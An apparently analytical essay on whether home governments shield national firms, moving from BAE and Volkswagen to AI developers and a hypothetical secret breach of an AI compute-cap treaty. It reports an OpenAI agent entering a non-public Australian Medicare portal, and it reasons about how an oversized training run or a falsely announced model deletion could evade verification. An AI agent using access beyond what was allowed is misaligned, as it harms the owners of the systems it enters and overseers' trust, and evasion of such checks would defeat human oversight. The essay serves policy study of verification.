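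The law lords did not settle what Article 5 means, because the director had said he would have made the same decision either way. The stronger reading seems to be that it allows no exception for national security. The article bars prosecutors from considering the "potential effect upon relations with another State", which would include a threat to withdraw cooperation. Most important relationships between states have a security side, so an unwritten exception could cover nearly every case the article was meant to reach. Britain could argue that the article does not mention national security, and that no government would have signed a treaty obliging it to risk its citizens' lives for a bribery trial. The stronger reading also leaves open what a prosecutor should do if the threat is real. In this case, the pressure came from the government whose officials had allegedly taken the money.

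The US Justice Department opened its own investigation in 2007. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to make false statements to the US government, including about its anti-bribery controls, and paid a $400 million fine. In a parallel British settlement, it admitted keeping poor accounting records over a radar sale to Tanzania and agreed to pay £30 million, most of it for the benefit of Tanzanians. The American penalty was more than eight times as large, and BAE did not plead guilty to bribery in either country.

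The Working Group on Bribery had criticised Britain for dropping the inquiry, and in 2008 it published a harsh review of the country's outdated bribery laws. Parliament replaced them with the Bribery Act 2010, which makes a company liable if it fails to prevent bribery on its behalf. As in Japan after the Toshiba Machine affair, outside pressure led to a better law but could not undo the lenient treatment of the firm.

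### Whether American prosecutions prompt action at home

BAE was one of the examples that led the political scientists Kaczmarek and Newman to look for a wider pattern. In *The Long Arm of the Law* (*International Organization*, 2011), they asked whether a country becomes more likely to enforce its own bribery law after the United States has acted against one of that country's firms.

They compiled data from 1998 to 2008 on the convention's original signatories, recording FCPA cases against each country's firms or nationals and the date of the country's own first enforcement action. They then used discrete event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. Holding their other variables constant, they found that the odds of a country's first case were about twenty times higher if the United States had already acted against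 one of that country's firms or nationals.

Odds are not the same as probability. If a country had, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of bringing its first case in a given year, its odds would be 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by twenty gives 20 to 49, or a probability of about 29 percent, which is still a very large effect. The study's explanation is that an American case disrupts a comfortable habit of not enforcing the law. Firms realise they may be punished anyway, domestic prosecutors gain support and resources, and opposition politicians have something to attack.

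The study cannot prove that American action caused the change. When a country's firms do a lot of business in corrupt markets, prosecutors at home and in the United States both have more bribery to find, so both may act without either influencing the other. The sample is also small. According to OECD data, only ten of the 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed an enforcement action by the end of 2008, so a few countries could change the estimate a good deal. A government's first case may also be a token one, brought against a minor exporter to quiet critics while its champions are left alone.

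*Transnational Legal Spillover*, a working paper by Acorn and Allen (2021), retested the finding with OECD data up to 2018. It still found that an American case made a country's first enforcement action more likely, but the effect was 80 to 85 percent smaller. When later actions were also counted, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. The paper then added a measure of each country's exposure to corruption, based on its exports to highly corrupt countries. Exposure predicted enforcement, and American action no longer did, even for first cases.

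The later result deserves more weight because it is based on ten more years of data. It suggests that a foreign prosecution is more likely to produce one case than a lasting change in how a government treats its firms. It doesn't rule out a modest effect from outside pressure, which could be hard to detect with so few countries.

Germany's treatment of Siemens, one of its largest industrial companies, also shows that a government can punish a national champion without waiting for a foreign government to act. Munich prosecutors raided the company's offices in November 2006, before any American case against it. In December 2008 Germany and the United States announced parallel settlements, and Siemens paid about $1.6 billion, split roughly evenly between them. According to an OECD study summarised by Anticor.world (2026), governments resolved 31 cases through such coordination between December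 2008 and March 2026. Coordination may explain part of the link that Kaczmarek and Newman found, because American investigators can supply evidence that a willing home state lacks.

### The outside enforcer has interests too

The United States began regularly prosecuting foreign firms for bribery only in the mid-2000s. According to Christensen, Maffett and Rauter in *Policeman for the World*, it completed 53 FCPA prosecutions from 1977 to 2004, almost none against foreign companies. In the following 15 years it completed over 300, more than a third against foreign firms. Brewster argues in the *Virginia Law Review* that the OECD convention made this possible, because once other states had accepted the ban on foreign bribery, American prosecutors could pursue foreign rivals along with domestic firms without seeming to impose a purely American rule.

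Some evidence suggests that US authorities treated foreign and American firms differently. *FCPA Enforcement Against U.S. and Non-U.S. Companies* found that settling a case cost foreign companies more than four times as much on average, though prosecutors may have pursued only the larger foreign cases. Cohen and Li (2024) found that the probability of action against foreign firms rose by over 21 percent before US Senate elections, with no matching rise for comparable American firms. The pre-election cases also tended to be weaker. A home government therefore sometimes has grounds to suspect political motives behind an American accusation.

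On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in the Justice Department's enforcement of the FCPA. According to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*, he said the law "sounds good on paper but in practicality, it's a disaster". In the executive order, he argued that excessive enforcement hurt American companies' ability to compete, and that national security depended on those companies winning strategic advantages abroad, such as in critical minerals and ports. The competition argument is hard to reconcile with Article 5, which bars enforcement decisions from being influenced by national economic interest.

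The pause led to revised guidelines in June 2025, under which prosecutors consider, among other things, whether a bribe cost identifiable American companies business. This steers them towards foreign competitors. The department had already dropped its case against two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company, in April 2025, shortly before their trial. Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the department kept enforcing the law in 2026 while seeking to dismiss some prominent older cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases under the same law, had opened no new cases in 2026 by that summer.

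The pause covered all firms, so it did not shield one particular company. The Cognizant dismissal comes closer to doing so, since prosecutors had already assembled the evidence for a trial, although the defendants were individuals and not the company. The episode also shows a weakness of relying on one powerful outside enforcer. American prosecutors could discourage Britain or Germany from shielding their firms, but no other country has much power to do the same to the United States. Other enforcers have continued to some extent. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025, and in 2026 the SFO reached its first deferred prosecution agreement (a deal in which a company accepts penalties and conditions to avoid a trial) in several years.

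### Volkswagen's hidden software

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a second test, with a clearer national champion. Volkswagen is Germany's largest carmaker, and the state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the voting rights and two seats on the supervisory board. The company installed software in its diesel cars that ran the full exhaust controls only when it detected a laboratory test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. European Union (EU) law prohibited such "defeat devices", so Volkswagen had broken a rule that Germany had accepted.

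Researchers and US regulators, not the German government, uncovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then questioned the company for over a year. Volkswagen blamed technical faults until September 2015, when it admitted cheating after the regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

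European authorities had reason to look for cheating earlier. In 2011 the European Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no national authority had searched for defeat devices before the scandal broke. The 2011 findings concerned diesel cars in general and were not evidence against Volkswagen, so the failure looks more like careless supervision than shielding. But under the EU's type-approval system, one country's authority certifies a car model and all the others must accept the certificate. This gave each authority little reason to be strict, because a manufacturer could take its next model to a different country.

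After Volkswagen's emissions cheating became public, Germany's type-approval authority, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), acted in October 2015. It rejected the company's plan for a voluntary recall and ordered a compulsory one for 2.4 million cars in Germany. It imposed no fine and accepted software updates as the remedy for most of the cars. In 2023 a court in Schleswig ruled that the KBA had been wrong to approve one of these updates, because the new software still reduced exhaust cleaning at ordinary outdoor temperatures.

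The criminal and financial consequences differed widely between the two countries:

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Cars affected | About 590,000 | About 2.4 million |
| Penalties on the company | $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties (2017) | €1 billion (2018), made up of a €5 million fine and €995 million in confiscated profits |
| Owners | Up to about $10 billion in buybacks and compensation under a 2016 settlement | Up to €830 million under a 2020 settlement, plus individual lawsuits |
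| Individuals | Prison terms of 40 months and seven years for two employees (2017) | Four former managers convicted in 2025, two of them sentenced to prison |

The German penalty covered 10.7 million cars worldwide and came to about €93 per car, compared with roughly $7,300 per car in the United States. Part of the gap comes from German law, which has no criminal liability for companies and capped the fine for a negligent breach of supervision at €5 million. The prosecutors in Braunschweig reached €1 billion only by also confiscating the profit. German law protected the company even without any official deciding to favour it, much as the short time limit for prosecution had helped Toshiba Machine.

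The American figure may be a poor measure of what a neutral government would have done. Volkswagen was a foreign company with a small share of the US market, so the United States had little to lose by punishing it. In the month the scandal broke, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million over an ignition fault linked to 124 deaths. Volkswagen paid nearly five times as much for an offence whose harm was more widely spread, although it had deliberately deceived regulators for years.

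### A second authority that can test and fine

On 8 December 2016 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings, which it uses when a member state breaks EU law, against seven countries. It accused Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom, which had type-approved Volkswagen Group cars, of failing to apply their own penalties to the company, and the Czech Republic, Greece and Lithuania of not having proper penalties in their law. The Commission also said that Germany and the United Kingdom had refused to share all the technical information from their national investigations, and withholding information is another method of shielding. Germany maintained that the compulsory recall was a sufficient response.

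Infringement proceedings are slow, and they target the state rather than the firm. The EU therefore also changed the rules for cars with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. National authorities must now test at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. For a fleet the size of Volkswagen's in Germany, the maximum would be €72 billion, though any fine must be proportionate.

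Under these powers the Commission can buy the same model and test it, so a manufacturer can no longer rely on one friendly authority to overlook a breach. But the Commission may not add its own fine to a national penalty for the same infringement, and it may not open a case if a member state has already punished or cleared the manufacturer in a final decision. This rule protects firms from double punishment, but as worded, it applies even if the national proceedings weren't serious. A government could impose a token fine on its own carmaker and so prevent the Commission from imposing a larger one.

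## How governments have treated their AI companies when foreign authorities acted

As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits how a company trains or releases its most capable models. Observers therefore cannot yet ask whether an AI developer's home government kept its word on such limits, as they could ask of Germany, which had accepted the emissions rules that Volkswagen broke. Governments have, however, had several chances to protect an AI developer, or its parent company, from a foreign authority.

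These episodes are indirect evidence of shielding. In most of them, the foreign authority was applying its own law, which the home state had never accepted, so defending the company did not shield it from international accountability. The episodes do show how much effort a government will put into defending such companies and what methods it will use.

### International limits in December 2026

The closest thing to an AI treaty is the framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The convention commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the only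 ratification, by the EU, on 15 May 2026.

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

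*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business paper Portfolio, gives two reasons for the delay in ratifying the convention. Ratifying requires parliamentary votes and legal reviews that signing does not. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would monitor how they carry out the convention, although it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

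The convention would bind companies only loosely. A party can apply the convention's principles directly to private firms or address the risks from those firms through "other appropriate measures". In the declarations made so far, Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it will rely on its own AI Act. The convention contains nothing like a cap on compute, so a developer could not breach it simply by training too large a model.

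The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, have agreed on less. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the American side, planned to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen that November to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency line. Earlier talks had produced little, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump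 team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The commitment covers armed forces' use of AI, so a private developer could hardly break it. The details of the emergency channel were still unsettled on the day of the summit, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

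That week, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reported. However, he then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). The second remark fairly describes L in the rule of thumb, the loss from holding a firm to account. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

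The EU's AI Act, now in force, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and puts models that could cause large-scale harm under closer scrutiny. Companies that break it face fines based on their worldwide turnover, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. France and Germany negotiated the law and agreed to be bound by it, while for the United States and China it is a foreign law that their companies must obey to sell in Europe.

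### American threats over foreign fines

On 21 February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*. In it he promised tariffs and other measures against governments whose fines, taxes or regulations discriminate against American companies, burden them disproportionately or are designed to transfer their money or intellectual property abroad. He also told the US Trade Representative to consider reviving investigations of digital services taxes, which some countries levy on the revenue of large online companies.

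By its terms, the memorandum does not cover fair fines for real offences. But the administration decides what is discriminatory, and no court or treaty body reviews its judgement before it acts. The threat has worked at least once, when Canada dropped its digital services tax within days of Trump breaking off trade talks over it in June 2025.

In January 2026, users of the social network X were making sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, of children with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and ministers said they would support blocking the site if it did not comply with British law. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary at the US State Department, said that nothing was off the table if Britain banned X. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, threatened legislation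 to sanction Britain. X then restricted what Grok could do with pictures of real people, and Britain did not block the site, so it is not known whether the American threats were serious.

Grok's images came closer to breaching an internationally agreed limit than the other American episodes. Britain and the United States have both ratified a UN protocol that obliges states to criminalise child sexual abuse material, and some of the images may have fallen under it. Rogers and Luna did not defend the images but objected to blocking a platform on free speech grounds. The American response was also mixed, as California's attorney general opened his own investigation of xAI that same week.

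The largest dispute began on 23 July 2026, when the European Commission fined Google €890 million in two decisions under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the biggest online companies treat competitors. Google owed €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel and flight services in search results, and €430 million for restricting how app developers could steer customers away from its Play Store, according to The News International's *Trump orders EU trade probe over $1B Google fine* (2026). The total was the largest the EU had imposed on one company under this law, according to Expansión's *La UE pagará un "precio muy alto" por multar a Google* (2026). Google also develops frontier AI models, but neither decision concerned them.

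Two days before the fine, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress had urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the EU's technology laws. On 24 July, Trump wrote that the United States would "immediately initiate" one, that the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed", and that he expected a substantial tariff. Google said it appreciated the government's engagement.

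### An investigation announced but apparently not opened

Trump invoked Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Under this law the Trade Representative investigates a foreign practice, requests consultations with the other government, and may impose tariffs after finding that the practice unfairly burdens American commerce. A president's social media post does not open an investigation, which formally begins when the Trade Representative publishes a notice. Mason wrote in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, but Trump could revive a dormant one into European digital taxes.

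By the end of November 2026, the Trade Representative had apparently not opened the investigation that Trump announced. The best evidence is a Townhall column that supports the investigation. *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), published on 28 November, urged the president to use his remaining powers by "formally initiating" it. A supporter would hardly have asked for this if it had already happened. An opinion column is weak evidence of what the Trade Representative did, but no published notice contradicts it.

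The tariffs that Washington proposed in late November came from an investigation into state support that creates excess manufacturing capacity, and were separate from the promised retaliation. The investigation covered the EU and 13 other economies. The Trade Representative proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods, the same rate as the ceiling in the two sides' July 2025 trade deal, according to Frankl (2026), *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*. Just before the Google post, the administration had also announced duties of at least 10 percent on goods from about 60 trading partners, on the different ground of forced labour.

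Trump may have been bluffing. Bloomberg's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026) noted that he had carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others. He may also have been unwilling to upset the 2025 trade deal, or have thought the threat alone would make the Commission hesitate over its next fine. The third explanation is the most troubling for an enforcer, because a government can easily repeat such a threat. A country smaller than the EU might well give in, as Canada did.

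European regulators reply that the Digital Markets Act applies to every company that is large enough, including the Chinese group ByteDance and the Dutch company Booking. But European politicians have given Washington some reason for suspicion. According to Townhall, the French minister Benjamin Haddad called the roughly $5 billion that Europe stood to collect from a single Google fine "a new revenue stream" for the EU budget. Accusations are easier to dismiss when the accuser keeps the fines, and a future AI treaty might avoid this problem by sending the money elsewhere.

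### Two cases in court

The Justice Department has also intervened for Musk's companies in court. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, mainly because anyone could buy the blue badge that had once marked a verified account, but also because X had failed to give researchers access to public data. In September 2026 the department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's attempt to annul the decision. According to Dow Jones Newswires' *USA schalten sich in EU-Verfahren gegen X und Musk ein*, the department objected to how the Commission had decided who counted as the provider of the service and wanted the outcome to respect the limits international law places on a state's jurisdiction.

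The department accepted that it might lose by arguing before the other side's judges. The Commission answered that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend the fine. The department's public statement also went beyond the question of jurisdiction. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, an Associated Press report, quotes an assistant attorney general accusing the Commission of trying to "control American engines of innovation and economic growth".

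Two months earlier the department had moved to intervene in a lawsuit in Mississippi. The civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups allege that xAI is breaching the federal Clean Air Act by powering a $20 billion AI data centre with dozens of gas turbines that lack a permit. The Associated Press counted both interventions as defences of a Musk company. An objection to foreign overreach cannot explain the Mississippi intervention, because the law and the plaintiffs are American. Musk's friendship with the president might explain it. It is hard to tell from these cases whether the administration was protecting AI or Musk.

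### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, and the agent obtained files that were not public. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

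The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them:

- 19 June: the agent enters the portal.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review of past agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
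- 11 September: the agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms the vulnerability.
- About 19 September: the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the incident.

OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion 83 days after it happened and 29 days after writing it down. Australian agencies then lost another nine days. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before OpenAI formally notified the government. If Altman already knew about the intrusion, the delay is hard to excuse, but nothing public establishes that he did.

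The Australian government ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Under the plan described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. This resembles the British offence of failing to prevent bribery, which Parliament created after the BAE affair.

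OpenAI will probably not pay any penalty. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution, but when a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. HeadTopics is a weak source because it compiles its stories partly by machine from other outlets, but the government has announced no case against the company. The full review remains unpublished, apparently for national security reasons.

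There is no public record of Washington intervening on OpenAI's behalf. It had little reason to, because shielding by the home state matters only when someone else is trying to punish the firm, and nobody was. Australia threatened no fine, and its law may not have allowed one. The country, where the harm occurred, also had its own motive for going easy on a foreign developer, since Albanese said he wanted AI to keep public support while it gained the investment.

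Australia's agencies had not detected the intrusion in nearly three months, and they learned of it because OpenAI searched its own records and chose to report what it found. A company that expected a large penalty might have searched less carefully. The Australian plan partly allows for this, since companies that report in time should receive some protection from penalties.

### American action against American developers

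The US government has also acted against its own AI companies. On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. A government determined to ignore its companies' conduct would not have opened it, and the FTC can demand documents that a foreign agency could not easily get. But the FTC has announced no findings or penalties, and opening an inquiry does not guarantee a thorough one. Japan's trade ministry opened an inquiry into Toshiba Machine in 1986 and closed it on the company's word.

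The day before, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had signed a White House accord on AI safety. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The government can now measure the companies against a published standard, but it is free not to.

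The Trump administration's conflict with Anthropic was much harsher. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

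Washington punished Anthropic for imposing more restrictions than the government wanted, so it does not protect every leading developer regardless of conduct. The case is much weaker evidence about whether Washington would punish a developer for exceeding a safety limit. It may even suggest that Washington would not, because a government that punishes a company for withholding a military capability evidently values that capability and would probably be reluctant to give it up over a treaty partner's complaint.

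Officials also disagree with one another. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over his relationship with an executive whose company American authorities suspect of diverting restricted chips to China. Trump said he would be open to Huang's return, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged a full investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times. Bessent also faulted the Commerce Department for not putting the executive's company on a trade blacklist, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. The chip restrictions are American law, not an internationally agreed limit, but the same president, Treasury and Commerce Department would have to decide how to treat a developer that broke such a limit.

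### Beijing's replies over DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and, by the company's account, cost much less. Foreign authorities began restricting its app within weeks. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on 30 January, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. Australia banned it from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads in February because of how the app handled personal data.

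The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded much as it does when Washington accuses a Chinese exporter. A spokesman said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. He accused other governments of overstretching national security and politicizing trade and technology, and promised to defend the lawful interests of Chinese firms. When South Korea acted, the ministry added that it always told Chinese companies abroad to obey local law.

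China is not known to have retaliated over DeepSeek, and it did not use the blocking rules that it used for its oil refiners in 2026. The company made some concessions in South Korea, where it admitted to the regulator that it had paid too little attention to the country's privacy law, changed its privacy terms, and returned to the app stores in April 2025. Beijing thus defended DeepSeek only verbally, and the company complied where it wanted access to the market. But the stakes were low, since a South Korean privacy rule does not limit what DeepSeek can build. They would be much higher if a government demanded to inspect its data centres, which none has done.

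### European lobbying for home developers

Unlike the governments in the American and Chinese episodes, European governments weakened a common limit before it bound anyone. In November 2023, during the last negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products build. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral, then a few months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and lobbying for it.

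The three governments did not get all they wanted. The final law imposes binding duties on all such models and heavier ones on the most powerful. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in the second group. Most other models face fairly light duties, with exemptions for many open models. President Macron criticized even this compromise, arguing that Europe should not regulate technology it would then fail to produce.

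Lobbying of this kind is legitimate. A state that negotiates a looser rule and then follows it has broken no promise, and France could reasonably argue that strict rules would entrench the large American companies. But it serves the same purpose as shielding, with much less risk. A government that secures a high threshold or a long exemption never has to hide evidence or refuse an inspector, because its company is not in breach. Lobbying also leaves little evidence, so a count of breaches and punishments will not include it.

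EU governments have less room to protect a developer when the AI Act is enforced than they had when it was negotiated. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. A French regulator therefore cannot clear Mistral's general-purpose models on its own, as a German regulator could have cleared Volkswagen before 2020. The French government can still lobby the Commission, as it did over the text of the law.

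## Whether a government would cover for an AI developer that broke an agreed limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and would require official approval for runs above 10^22. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed cap. Suppose that the United States and China agreed to a similar cap, that a leading developer then secretly trained a model using as much computation as R1, and that good evidence of this reached its home government.

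The rule of thumb L > p × S + H makes it possible to compare this government with those in the weapons cases. L stands for the loss from punishing the firm, p for the chance of exposure, S for the penalty that follows and H for the harm of leaving the firm unchecked. Very roughly, the three cases looked like this:

| | Pakistan and A.Q. Khan | Japan and Toshiba Machine | China and Li Fangwei |
|---|---|---|---|
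| L | High: a trial could have exposed army officers and nuclear secrets | Low: Japan's security did not depend on the firm | Low: he was a small trader |
| p | High: the pardon and the refused interviews were public | Low in 1986, near certain after the press reports of March 1987 | High: American officials complained for years |
| S | Near zero | Near zero in 1986, billions of dollars in 1987 | Low |
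| H | Low: the danger fell mostly on other countries | Moderate: Soviet submarines threatened Japan too | Low: Iran's missiles threatened other countries |

### What punishment would cost the government

AI probably makes L much larger than it was for Japan, or for China in the Li case, because governments increasingly see their leading developers as part of their defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Xi Jinping has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. The developers encourage this view. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the argument, has written that the prospect of the Chinese Communist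 Party leading in AI is among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI.

Pakistan's handling of A.Q. Khan is the closest precedent, but trying him would mainly have threatened secrets and reputations. Pakistan already had the bomb when the scandal broke, and removing Khan from his laboratory in 2001 had not changed that. A government that had to switch off its best developer's newest model would lose the capability itself.

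The size of that loss depends on what the treaty partners demand. If they accepted a fine or the prosecution of a few managers, the government could punish the firm and keep the model, so it would have little reason to shield anyone. If they insisted that the firm delete the model, L would be large. The government might then be tempted to announce a false deletion, since engineers can copy a model's files.

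Fear of a rival gives a government more reason to shield its developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Suspending the leading American developer for half a year could therefore use up most of the lead, unless other American firms filled the gap. Under a treaty the rival has to stop too, so officials need to fear this only if they think the rival is cheating. They may well think so, because Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips. Japan had no such worry when it punished Toshiba Machine, because the Soviet Union gained nothing from the punishment.

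Having several domestic developers reduces L, and the United States has at least five. Washington has already acted against one of them, Anthropic. Besides the supply-chain dispute in early 2026, the Commerce Department told the company that June to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes this in a passage that the paper says an AI model largely wrote, though the passage relies on a letter that Bloomberg published. The episode suggests that the government can do without one developer's public products for a time. It is weaker evidence of how the government would respond to a treaty breach, because here it was protecting its own security and no foreign state had asked it to act.

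Competition between developers also does less to discourage a government from covering for one of them than it seems to. A developer that breaks the cap may become indispensable because the breach gives it a model that nobody else has. If several domestic firms had trained above the cap, punishing one would also lead foreign governments to ask about the others.

### The chance of discovery

In all three weapons cases, goods crossed a border. Inspectors could take samples from equipment in Libya, and Toshiba Machine's products stood two storeys high in Leningrad. An oversized training run leaves files that can stay on the developer's own computers and never leave the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that checking companies' public products would miss models they use only internally.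 It adds that finding a data centre is far from knowing what its chips did.

The run might also be easier to hide than its size suggests. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100, 1,000 chips would need about 46 days to perform 4 × 10^24 operations. Frontier developers already use roughly hundreds of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips running for several months, and warn that it may be hard to distinguish small violations from statistical noise with methods based on sampling. A run four times the cap could therefore be too small for these checks to catch reliably.

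Better training methods will make such runs smaller still. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer three years from now could match today's model with one twenty-seventh of the operations. Such a run might not exceed the cap, which is why their draft restricts research as well as computing.

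The main reason to think that p might still be substantial is that someone involved could report the breach. For example, if 200 employees know about it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it abroad in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. With 1,000 employees, it is about 63 percent. This assumes that they decide independently, which a government can prevent by vetting the staff, moving the work to a guarded site or prosecuting the first person who talks. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and they cite reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

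Rival firms may also report a breach, since they hire one another's engineers and would gain if a competitor had to stop. But a report raises p only if it reaches someone outside the home government who can act on it. In the Toshiba Machine case, the insider's letter ended up with the ministry that had approved the exports.

Outsiders would have to discover the shielding as well as the breach. Pakistan openly refused to let foreigners interview Khan. It would be much harder to contradict a government that said it had examined a developer's records and found no breach.

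### The penalty other states could impose

The penalty a government would face for shielding a developer depends more on the country than on the technology. France or South Korea would be in roughly Japan's position in 1987, with export markets to lose and an alliance to protect. The United States and China are much harder to punish. Scher and colleagues would initially put their proposed treaty under an executive council of those two governments, so if one were accused, only the other could judge it.

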